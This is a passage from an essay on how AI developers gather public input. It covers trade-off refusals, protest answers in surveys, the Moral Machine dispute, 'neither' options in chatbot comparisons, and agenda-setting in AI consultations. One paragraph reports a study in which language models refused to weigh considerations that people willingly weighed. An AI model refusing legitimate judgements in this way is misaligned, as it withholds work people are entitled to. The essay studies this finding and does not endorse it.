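2. Frank has six more points of candour than Reserved and six fewer of restraint. A 50% chance requires equal scores, so *b* is also 2.2.
3. The model concludes that Carla would trade one point of candour for one point of restraint.
4. It also predicts that she would choose Franker over Reserved 90% of the time. If the organiser asked her, she would toss the coin again.

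Carla never endorsed the one-for-one rate, which came from the pair that the organiser happened to show her. Suppose the organiser had instead paired Frank with an answer that scored 5 for candour and 8 for restraint, and she had tossed a coin over that pair too. Frank would have three more points of candour than the other answer and six fewer of restraint, so the model's rate would be one point of candour for two of restraint.

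In real training data, the organiser probably wouldn't see the coin tosses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison between any two answers to a request. A single click from Carla looks the same as one from someone who feels strongly. With many raters, clicks like hers may make a group look evenly divided when some members have refused to take a side.

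The model also handles input other than refusals badly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce, and that pairwise choices are not enough to identify what different types of rater want. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model as a deliberately simple approximation, not a claim that human values really fit on one scale. That is fair as long as developers don't treat the fitted scores as what the public said. The dispute over the Moral Machine, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, is partly about the same mistake.

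Software can record a refusal if its designers allow for one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a system in which a person compares two examples of an AI's behaviour and gives one of four labels, including "incomparable". Its mathematics applies to any number of objectives and doesn't assume that the person has hidden weights for them. However, the paper proves that no model meeting its requirements can have a convex error function, the bowl-like shape that lets software find the best fit by repeatedly reducing the error. Training may therefore settle on a poor fit. A developer could still collect the "incomparable" label, report how often people used it, and leave those pairs out of training.

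### Protest answers in environmental surveys

Economists have dealt with refusals for decades because governments want to know what forests, rivers and wildlife are worth to the public. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a programme, such as protecting a wetland, and ask what people would pay for it. Some people refuse to name a figure, or say they would pay nothing, even though they care a great deal about the wetland.

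Researchers usually identify these "protest" answers by asking people why they gave them. Someone who can't afford to pay, or doesn't think the wetland is worth it, has given a genuine zero. Someone who says that the polluter should pay, that they don't trust the government with the money, or that nature shouldn't have a price has protested. Some reasons, such as "I already pay enough tax", could fit either category, and researchers don't all count the same reasons as protests. Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues found in *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation* (1999) that people who agree to pay can hold the same objections. A researcher who removes only the objectors who said zero therefore treats similar opinions differently.

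*Determinants of Protest Responses in Environmental Valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) reviewed many surveys and found that protest answers made up about 18% of answers on average, with wide variation between surveys. Some people who give protest answers object to the payment method and would answer a different question, while others resemble Carla. *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (Spash and Hanley, 1995) found that a significant proportion of respondents refused to trade biodiversity for other goods at all.

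How researchers treat these answers can change the survey's result. Suppose 60 of 100 households would pay an average of £50 a year to protect a wetland, 20 give a genuine zero, and 20 protest.

| Treatment of the 20 protests | Average per household |
|---|---|
| Keep them as zeros | £30.00 |
| Drop them | £37.50 |
| Estimate that they would pay £10 each | £32.00 |
| Estimate that they would pay £50 each | £40.00 |

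If the programme costs £35 per household, it fails when the researchers count the protests as zeros and passes when they drop them. Counting them as zeros treats people who consider the wetland priceless as if it were worthless to them. Dropping them assumes that these people would on average have paid the same as everyone else. Taking the protesters literally is no better because, as Baron and Leshner point out, the average becomes infinite if even one person says that a forest is infinitely valuable. A median would avoid that problem, but it would hide how strongly that person feels.

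Some researchers use a statistical model instead. Strazzera and colleagues (2003), in *Modelling Zero Values and Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, jointly estimated whether people protest and how much they would pay. Like Berinsky's correction for "don't know" answers, this approach depends on assumptions about people whose answers are missing. It makes sense for someone who would pay through a charity but not through a tax, because that person has a figure to estimate. But it also assigns a figure to people who have none because they think pricing the wetland is wrong.

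Changing the question can help more than changing how the answers are analysed. In 1993, a panel of economists and other experts advising the US government on oil-spill damages recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a programme at a stated cost, as in a referendum. It also recommended an explicit "no answer" option, with a follow-up question asking people why they chose it. People find it easier to vote yes or no than to name a price, and those who think the exchange is unfair can say so. Organisers of public input on AI could use almost the same method by asking people to vote on a complete rule, letting them decline, and asking those who decline why.

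### Writing a rule without an exchange rate

The chatbot has to do something when a user asks about abortion, but this doesn't mean Carla must supply a rate. The developer can choose a rule and take responsibility for it without claiming that she made the trade-off. Over many decisions, its choices may come to imply a rate of the developer's own.

One option is to treat a value as a fixed limit, as developers already do with some of their rules. Such limits are easiest to combine when each forbids an action. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model can always obey all its hard constraints at once, because it can always refuse. This works when a participant's protected value is a prohibition. But Tanner and Medin found that protected values were more often associated with a duty to act than with a ban on acting. If one person thinks a chatbot must always answer candidly and another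 thinks it must never influence anyone on abortion, refusing to discuss abortion breaks the first person's rule.

Somebody must also decide which values become limits. If every participant can set one, a single person can control the result, and two people with conflicting limits can make any result impossible. Enríquez and colleagues propose a narrow floor that AI must not go below, with a wide band of legitimate trade-offs above it. A disagreement belongs in the band if no external standard shows that one side is right, and if the AI would stay accurate, competent, honest and lawful whichever side it adopted. The choice between candour and restraint would probably belong in the band, since a chatbot can withhold its opinion without lying. Carla's refusal would therefore not make either value a limit.

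Too many limits can also make a model more rigid than the public. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models choose between patients. The models often refused to weigh a patient's serious crimes against considerations such as having dependent children, even when people were willing to. Limits are best kept for cases where participants still support them after considering hard examples.

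Recording the two options as incomparable represents Carla's view more accurately, and it can still help the developer choose. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes picking the best option, which requires comparing all of them, from picking one that no other option is better than. Carla's answers rule out Frank, because Franker is better. The developer can then choose between Franker and Reserved on other grounds, such as other participants' votes or which rule would be easier to reverse. It could also report that some participants declined to rank the two, much as OpenAI's "unacceptable" marks preserved objections to particular answers.

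Philosophers worry that this freedom could lead someone, through a series of permitted choices, to an option they consider worse than the one they started with. Suppose the developer starts with Franker, switches to Reserved a year later, and then switches to Frank. Carla's answers permit each switch, but she considers Frank worse than Franker. The developer can prevent this by keeping a record of the rules it has used and never adopting one that Carla considers worse than an earlier one.

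Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out tensions between reasonable views instead of smoothing them over, which they call "signalling". This is often a good way to answer, but it isn't neutral between Carla's two values, because a chatbot that only describes the conflict has chosen restraint.

The organiser can also ask about procedures. Fiske and Tetlock favour helping people reflect on when each way of making decisions is appropriate, instead of leaving everything to elections or cost-benefit analysis. Carla may have clear views on who should choose the rule, whether users should be able to change it, and when someone should review it, and she can give those views without saying what candour is worth.

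This probably suits people who think comparing the values is wrong, although they may still dislike the rule that results. It does less for someone who holds one value as absolute, because a fair procedure can still produce a rule that violates that value. Procedures also let a developer easily postpone an awkward decision or pass it to a committee. To meet the objection that something must be decided, the procedure needs a deadline, a default rule until then, and a named body that will explain its choice to people like Carla.

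## What people answer when they may decline the dilemma

An organiser who offers no way to decline can't tell how many participants would have declined. The clearest evidence comes from studies of self-driving cars. In 2018 researchers reported whom people around the world wanted such a car to spare when it could not save everyone. Two psychologists then asked similar questions with one extra option, and most of the majorities for saving one kind of person over another disappeared.

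### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) described a website that collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes that could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could not pass, rate the outcomes as equal or say that the car should ignore who the victims were.

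A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve were two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, number of lives, and humans against pets. The software also randomly varied three more factors, for nine in all: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

To separate these factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. Because the other features vary at random, they balance out over many choices. Suppose people face 1,000 dilemmas that set young against old, and they spare the young 745 times and the old 255 times. The effect of age is the difference, 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is what Awad and colleagues found. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists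 the effects of all nine factors. The last column below is calculated from those effects.

| Whom people spared more often | Effect | Most choices that could have ignored the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 42% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 49% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 51% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 65% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 65% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 84% |
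| Women over men | 0.12 | 88% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 90% |
| Those spared by staying on course | 0.06 | 94% |

Someone who ignores age will spare the young about half the time, which adds nothing to the effect. An effect of 0.49 could mean that 49% of people always favoured the young and 51% ignored age, or that everybody leaned moderately towards the young. The average is the same, but only in the first case is the public deeply divided about whether age should count.

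Awad and colleagues knew that their results conflicted with the official advice of a German ethics commission, which had said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. They did not conclude that the commission was wrong, and they warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, partly because the participants had selected themselves. But they suggested that the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young could be "building blocks" for machine ethics, and they predicted a strong backlash if children were killed by a car that gave them no special status.

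### Adding a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. Asking whether to kill men or women assumes that the car should treat them differently. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how companies should program autonomous vehicles, with one question for each of eight factors. Some participants had to choose between the two groups, while others could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

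When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but when they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on every other factor except the number of lives.

The new option did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that it saved everyone. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray replaced it with one in which the car decides "who to kill and who to save" without considering, for example, whether the person is a man or a woman. Equal treatment was still the most common choice on gender, fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The table also includes the results on age and number of lives that Paulo and colleagues took from the supplementary data.

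| Factor | Forced to choose | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The bottom row suggests that the first wording confused people. It is hard to believe that four in ten really wanted a car to be indifferent between killing one person and killing several.

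In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die. The other's also depended on age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. This was a forced choice too, and it bundled age with features that hardly anyone wanted to use. Someone who would save a child before an adult, but was appalled by saving executives before homeless people, had to give up one of these views. The result is therefore good evidence against using all three features together, but weak evidence about using age alone.

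### The original team's reply

In Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the original team accepted that its users had no way to state a preference for equality. But users who thought that cars should ignore age could have acted on that view by ignoring age in every dilemma and deciding on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list instead of near the top.

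The team also objected to the wording, pointing out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately as Bigman and Gray's first version and would attract far fewer votes. The wording change in the second study was milder, yet the share choosing equality still fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording probably explains much of this drop, but some of it may come from a difference in samples, since the first study's were designed to resemble the US and UK populations and the second used an ordinary online panel of Americans.

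The strongest part of the reply is its previously unpublished data. After finishing their 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant that age should not matter. More than 99% of the users who saw the page, 585,531 in all, moved at least one slider.

Users' slider answers mostly agreed with their choices in the dilemmas. They leaned clearly towards sparing humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common slider position was the middle, and these factors had also shown weak effects in the dilemmas. The answers clearly differed only on social status, where users had tended to spare higher-status people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. The team suggested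 that the dilemmas had revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are an imperfect test, though, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, so people who wanted equality had to correct themselves. Paulo and colleagues suggest that some may have left a slider near its starting point to look consistent. To address this, the team also ran the analysis on only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. This reduces the problem, but the starting point may still influence someone who moves a slider halfway to the middle.

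### What each side has shown

The two sides disagree less than their headline figures suggest. In Bigman and Gray's own forced question, respondents had only gender to decide by, and 87.7% saved women. That is a gap of about 75 points between women and men, compared with 12 points in the Moral Machine, where people could also decide by the traffic light or by who was in the car. The Moral Machine had therefore already found that gender mattered little, and Bigman and Gray showed that a blunter forced question would have hidden this.

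On most factors, the third option and the sliders lead to the same conclusion. People want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and to save more lives rather than fewer. Both methods also show support for sparing people who obey the law, though the majority was narrow in Bigman and Gray's second study. The important exception is age, where slider responses favour the young but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality.

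The missing option made a real difference to the results on status. A government that had read only the 2018 results might have thought that the public wanted cars to favour the rich, but both later methods suggest that the public doesn't want this. The original team deserves credit for publishing the evidence.

Its argument that users could have ignored a factor is sound for some views but not others. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some people have views about a whole rule that do not settle any single case. Suppose someone wants men and women to make up equal shares of the people cars kill. Whether the car should spare the man in one accident depends on what it does in all the others, so this person has no correct answer to give. Flanigan and Si prove that choices between two outcomes in single cases can't reveal the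 most extreme views of this kind, however many choices a person makes.

Researchers still use the Moral Machine's weights. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests voting methods by treating 137 countries as voters, each with 24 moral weights learned from the data. In some simulations, these countries judge thousands of random dilemmas and take a side in each. This is a reasonable way to test voting methods, but the results don't show what those countries want.

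### Equality, refusal to choose and rejection of the scenario

Bigman and Gray interpreted the third option as a preference for equality, but people can have at least three reasons for taking it.

| Reason | What the person might say | What the person wants from the car |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for equality | "It shouldn't matter who they are." | A rule that ignores personal features |
| Refusal to choose | "I won't decide which of them dies." | Possibly any rule, if somebody else picks it |
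| Rejection of the scenario | "Why is the car going too fast to stop?" | Better brakes, a lower speed or no such car |

Only the first answers the question. The second is close to trade-off refusal, and the third rejects the framing, or is outright opposition if the person wants no self-driving cars at all.

Even a sincere preference for equality doesn't settle what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" here usually means impartiality, which determines only what the car should ignore. The car also needs a rule for acting, such as choosing at random, alternating between the two kinds of victim, or always staying on course. If a woman is in the road and swerving would kill a man, staying on course is impartial, but it doesn't give the two an equal chance of surviving.

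They gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the third option was one of these rules. Participants chose that option 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76%, followed by random choice at 67% and taking turns at 61%. Support also depended on the victims.

| Dilemma | Chose an impartial rule |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |

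Support for ignoring age was 77% when the option was worded as equal treatment, 61% when it mentioned killing, and 41% when it described exactly what the car would do. The samples differ and the last one is small, but the decline suggests that many people favor treating young and old equally in general and hesitate once they see what it involves. In the experiment, some people may also have wanted the car to stay on course because they were reluctant to make it act, without caring much about impartiality.

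Some later designs still have this confusion. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups discuss a self-driving-car dilemma with an AI teammate, added an option to treat all lives equally in response to the criticism of forced choice. The paper describes this option as randomisation, but other rules could also treat all lives equally. If one person is on the left and three are on the right, a random choice kills the three half the time.

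McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) come closer to measuring refusal in *Indecision Modeling*. They asked 122 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each person answered 15 questions. About half had to pick a patient, and the rest could also choose to flip a coin.

| Group | For the more popular patient | For the other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick | 751 | 149 | not offered |
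| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, they did so in 30% of their answers. The more popular patient got 83% of the votes when people had to choose, but gets 89% if an organiser drops the coin flips and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. If the people who had to choose and those who could flip a coin were otherwise alike, about 71% of those who flipped would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose. Many of them evidently leaned towards one patient but preferred not to decide.

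McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons for choosing a coin flip. The patients may seem too similar, both or neither may seem deserving, or each may have an advantage the other lacks. Some people also feel they shouldn't play God. The choice does not show which of these reasons applies, and a person who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance would make it too.

An organiser that uses language models to stand in for participants may lose such answers altogether. *Who Gets the Kidney?* offered the same kind of coin flip to people and models, and the models rarely chose it. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "neither patient deserves the kidney" made little difference.

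None of these options lets a participant reject the scenario. The philosopher John Harris rejected it from outside the experiment in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), calling the Moral Machine useless and naive. He argued that it reduced serious legal and moral questions to a computer game and that snap reactions were wrongly taken for public morality. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, that a survey can inform lawmakers without binding them, and that philosophers' own intuitions also shift with the order and wording of a question. They also suggest that some participants might have liked to leave the decision to experts. Their reply is a good defence of surveying the public, but a weaker defence of giving participants only two choices.

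A German law of July 2021 bars a self-driving car's system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics when the car can't avoid harming someone. This matches the answers Bigman and Gray's participants gave on gender and status, but it also forbids favoring the child, which many people in every one of these studies would do.

### "Neither" and "both are bad" when people compare chatbots

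People who compare chatbot answers face a similar format with lower stakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators have to give a rating even when they have no stable view, a particular problem on subjects such as political neutrality. Few human preference datasets let annotators say that neither answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that this response seems to carry no useful information about the two.

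Flanigan and Si simulated people who cared about five things to different degrees and were sometimes torn or indifferent. When these simulated people could report being undecided, software usually learned their priorities faster than it did from forced choices, even under ideal conditions. An undecided answer shows that the considerations on each side nearly balance, which narrows down how much weight the person could be giving each one. When the simulated people tossed a coin instead of reporting indecision, the learned rule lost only 0.5% of the available value on average, but 21% in the worst case. Real people may report indecision less reliably, and some would not accept that refusing to choose reveals how they weigh the considerations.

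Some projects let participants decline to choose, though their instructions vary. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators who judged two possible actions could answer "neutral", and did so in 7% of about 23,000 responses. The researchers counted each neutral answer as half a vote for either side, the method that failed in the kidney study. Here the method made little difference because neutral answers were so few, and leaving them out did not change the main conclusions.

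*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators mark "neither response is valid", but only for egregious faults. If both answers did what the user asked without a critical error, annotators had to prefer one, which kept them from skipping hard comparisons. Edith, who thinks chatbots should not discuss abortion at all, could not use this option to reject two accurate and helpful answers about abortion, because both would count as valid.

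The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Users can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Users called both answers bad in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in 18.7%.

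Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed the same. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes also stayed the same. Users still agreed about which model was better, but became less willing to accept either. Harder questions did not seem to explain this, and individual users became harsher over time. The most likely reason is that they had got used to better models.

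Calling both answers bad therefore judges them against a standard, which a ranking can't express. Rating systems often don't distinguish this judgement from a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws, a share that suggests they had combined ties with "both are bad". The usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good and move their scores closer together. Tang and colleagues predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored draws, which were more common on easy questions than on hard ones. Ignoring draws is a sensible way to improve a ranking, but it discards the evidence that people found neither answer acceptable.

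Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot answers on abortion. The first gives the chatbot's own view and the second sets out the arguments. Forty people prefer the first, 25 prefer the second, 10 call it a tie and 25 say that both are bad. The first answer wins with 62% if the organiser ignores the last two groups, and with 57.5% if it splits their votes evenly. Neither figure shows that a quarter of the participants rejected both answers. Carla still has no button that matches her view, since she refuses to rank the answers but doesn't consider them tied.

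The organiser could record more by first asking whether each answer is acceptable and then asking which is better, with "I can't or won't say" as a possible reply. Edith could then reject both answers, and Carla could accept both without ranking them. If the organiser repeats the exercise a year later, it should include some of the original answers, as Chen and colleagues recommend for model ratings, to tell whether the chatbot has got worse or the public has become harder to please.

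## Rejecting the question

Letting people reject every answer helps Edith but does little for Dev, who objects to the question itself. People who reject a question may object to its wording, options or scope, or to the organiser's right to ask it.

| Target | AI example | What might meet the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Dev says that a chatbot has no "own view" on abortion | A rewritten statement |
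| Options | Five of 14 people in OpenAI's survey found all four answers to a request unacceptable | More answers, including a refusal to help |
| Scope | A juror in Brussels complained that nobody could debate whether to use AI at all | An earlier question about whether to build the system |
| Right to ask | People at a meeting in Taiwan mostly agreed that AI companies should not decide what counts as biased output | A different organiser or decision-maker |

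Organisers can easily mistake an objection to the scope for outright opposition. The Brussels juror wanted a debate about whether to use AI and might have voted for it afterwards, whereas Edith would vote against it. Organisers may also be tempted to treat every objection as a complaint about wording, because wording is the easiest thing to change. Even if the organiser replaced "its own view" with "an opinion", Dev would still think the company shouldn't be polling the public on this.

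### Power over the agenda

In the 1950s, many American political scientists measured power by who got their way in public decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this misses half of the subject, because people also have power if they can sustain values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up at all. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues. Those who dominate may do this without realising it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

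Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. A citizens' commission there never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. They replied that the mayor might have proposed only what the commission would accept. High agreement in a public input process may have a similar cause, since an organiser who asks only about safe subjects will find little conflict.

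Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of nondecisions is suggestive but not useful for research. He thought that it fails to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community does things, and that the ordinary study of decisions could do the same job. This objection is reasonable when the subject is a whole city, where nobody can list all the issues that never came up. It has less force against a consultation, where somebody chose the question, briefed the moderators and deleted statements, and a researcher can examine each of these decisions.

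Wynne (2006), in *Public engagement as means of restoring trust in science*, looked at official attempts to win back public trust through dialogue. Officials said they had given up the idea that people mistrust science because they know too little about it, but they kept coming up with new versions of it. Wynne saw this as a symptom of a deeper failure by scientific and policy institutions to discuss their own culture as a possible cause of the mistrust. An AI company does something similar if it asks the public how a chatbot should talk about abortion but never how the company itself should make decisions.

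Stirling (2008), in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, distinguishes closing down, where an organiser aims for one recommendation, from opening up, where the aim is to show decision-makers how the answer depends on the assumptions behind the question. In the abortion example, an organiser who wanted to close down would report that 60% agree. One who wanted to open up would add that this result assumes chatbots will discuss abortion and the company will set the rule, and would report what people want if either assumption is dropped. Stirling doesn't think consulting the public is automatically more open than consulting experts, because an organiser can frame either one to justify a decision it already favours.

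### Why organisers narrow the question

Organisers nevertheless have good reasons to keep a question narrow. Participants have limited time, somebody must be able to act on the answer, and results from different groups are hard to compare unless the groups discussed the same thing. Participants also need examples of usable answers. Collective Constitutional AI supplied sample rules and still removed about three-quarters of the statements that participants wrote, some of them as irrelevant.

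*Replicating participatory devices* (Laurent, 2009) describes two citizens' panels on nanotechnology that show the reasons for narrowing a question and the drawbacks of doing so. The American panel ran at six sites in 2008. Its organisers wanted to find out whether deliberation works, and they measured this partly with a test of factual knowledge, which required a fixed subject. They therefore narrowed the subject to human enhancement, meaning technology that improves people's abilities. When participants in the online sessions asked about the health risks of nanotechnology, moderators reminded them that the topic was human enhancement.

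The French panel, which the Île-de-France regional council set up in 2006, covered nanotechnology as a whole. Two members of the organising committee wrote an introduction that described nanotechnology as a programme tied to visions of the future. Other members, and the polling company that ran the panel, objected that this was not factual, and the panel received press articles instead. One panel member, whom Laurent calls Louis, then made much the same point as the introduction. He wanted to question the whole research programme, while the facilitator wanted the panel to discuss its applications. The facilitator found him impossible to work with and was pleased to see the other panel members bond against him. Louis eventually gave up trying to get his criticism into the recommendations.

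The polling company also remembered Louis as someone who saw conspiracies everywhere, which probably hurt his case. But his main objection was not eccentric, since the committee's president thought the panel should examine nanotechnology as a matter of science policy. The panel did recommend more research into toxicity, more public oversight and tighter control of private companies. The framing gave it plenty of room to criticise how nanotechnology was developing, but very little to ask why the programme existed.

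I think the organisers' reasons justify ending with a narrow question. They don't show that the organisers should choose it alone, or that participants should have no way to challenge it.

### The Recursive Public project

One of the ten teams that OpenAI funded tried starting with an open question and narrowing it later. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran the project with the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that uses online tools to involve the public in lawmaking. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) uses "recursive" to mean feeding the results of one discussion into the next.

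The team recruited 528 people internationally, 327 through a global youth network and 212 in Taiwan, though they say elsewhere that just over 700 took part in the online consultations. They had no recruitment budget and relied on newsletters, social media and personal contacts. In the international group, 52% came from the UK, about 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. The agenda therefore came from people already interested in the subject, and probably included few views from those who avoid it.

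In the first round, the international group used Polis to say what the priorities for governing AI should be. The team supplied some seed statements, and the final list had 389 statements. An AI tool then sorted 250 of them by meaning into nine clusters, which an analyst interpreted. Each of the 250 had more than five votes, with more than 75% of voters giving the same answer.

Participants raised many issues that a question about chatbot behaviour would have excluded. They wanted governance to consider AI's energy use (68 agreed and 5 disagreed), and companies to ask permission before training models on people's data and to pay for it. They rejected a global AI agency but supported a permanent international forum. Several statements called for spreading control of AI beyond the companies that make it. One of the most popular statements, "We need less discussion on how to moralise AI", won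 by 42 votes to 4. This complaint could refer to preachy chatbots, academic ethics or consultations like this one.

The open round also supports the organisers' case for narrow questions. Participants agreed by 77 votes to 3 that "we" need to educate people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. This statement is so general that it is hard to disagree with, and a developer would struggle to know what to do about it.

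The second round asked what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local differences in culture or law, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether the AI's answers should change with the location. The team's plan was to move contentious subjects from the first round to this "deep dive", but Devine and colleagues don't say who chose the question. None of the nine clusters is mainly about it, but this is weak evidence that it didn't come from participants, because the map left out the most divisive statements. OpenAI, however, had listed a question in almost the same words when it invited applications for the grants in May 2023. The question closest to an actual decision therefore probably came from the funder, although participants shaped the broad agenda.

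| Round | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agenda, international group | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Deep dive, youth group | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Deep dive, Taiwan | 75 | 43 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that agreement on broad questions may break down when people face narrower ones. The youth group fits this well, but the Taiwanese group less so, because 57% of its statements still reached 70% agreement. The result therefore also depends on who takes part and what they write.

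Some participants didn't accept the second question as asked. The team used Claude to sort the youth group's statements into themes, and it put 12 of 54 in a theme about regulating AI that took no position on the question. (The counts of youth statements vary within the project's report.) The reported totals for this theme, 186 agree votes and 13 disagree votes, would make it the most popular of the three, but the theme totals are unreliable. The theme in favour of adapting to local norms is listed with only 104 disagree votes in total, while a single statement, that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, drew 195. The votes on individual statements are more reliable. The youth group agreed, by 102 votes to 36, that AI should not make decisions when there is an ethical dilemma, which challenged something the question took for granted.

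In Taiwan, about 40 people also met in person. They argued about whether AI should adapt its output to local culture, but most agreed that users should be able to switch it themselves. Most also agreed that AI companies should not determine whether an output is biased, although they couldn't agree on who should. The question about culture had led them to discuss who should have authority, and the companies in question included OpenAI, the intended audience for the results.

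The team sent the results to OpenAI, returned them to the participants and published them. vTaiwan's usual process ends with a decision by Taiwan's parliament, but no decision was attached to this pilot. Devine and colleagues recommended a follow-up that would bring a few groups together around one concrete company decision and give them limited power over it. Their project shows that an open round can produce an agenda different from the developer's, but it couldn't show whether a developer would change its plans as a result.

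### Being handed a problem

A citizens' jury in Brussels shows what participants lose when the organiser sets the scope beforehand. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), Pop Stefanija and Heyman give an unusually frank account of the jury, which they helped organise. The jury considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. The organisers selected 20 residents by lottery from about 100 volunteers. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

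The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. They thought the question was legitimate but felt that their project, which was about AI, required a narrower focus. One juror wrote afterwards that the process was biased, mainly because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary, [or] desirable to use … at all".

Pop Stefanija and Heyman contrast this with the "problem-posing" approach of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. In Freire's method, people start from their own lives and work out what the problem is through dialogue, which a teacher guides without deciding where it goes. A citizens' jury usually starts from an issue that already worries the public. In Brussels no such public existed, so the researchers created one for a problem they had defined themselves. They also chose a computer scientist and a legal scholar as expert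 witnesses. Members of local energy-sharing groups, who might have suggested other ways to deal with a shortage, could in principle have spoken but didn't take part.

The jurors partly reopened the question anyway. The exercise became emotional when they had to choose which of two fictional households should get electricity, and the researchers saw an implicit conclusion that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve. The first of the jury's seven principles was that the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs. This might mean a minimum supply for each household, or it might be a way of rejecting the premise that anyone has to go without.

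The restriction is harder to defend because nobody had built the system yet, so the researchers could easily have asked the jurors whether anyone should. The jurors were much less able to say how it should work, because the researchers couldn't answer their repeated questions about what data it would use. The jurors ended up with general principles about fairness, privacy and transparency, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit look much like the lists that experts write. But without a second jury that was free to discuss whether to use AI, nobody can tell how much the restriction changed the result.

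Larger processes will face the same choice. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies, 2024) used interviews and workshops to develop several options for a global citizens' deliberation, which would bring people affected by AI into the places where others make decisions about it. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes connecting local deliberation with international meetings. This connection would be more useful if local groups could put questions on the international agenda as well as answer them. But an open agenda takes more work in a worldwide process, because people have to propose, translate and compare questions before anyone can start answering them.

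### Ways to let participants change the question

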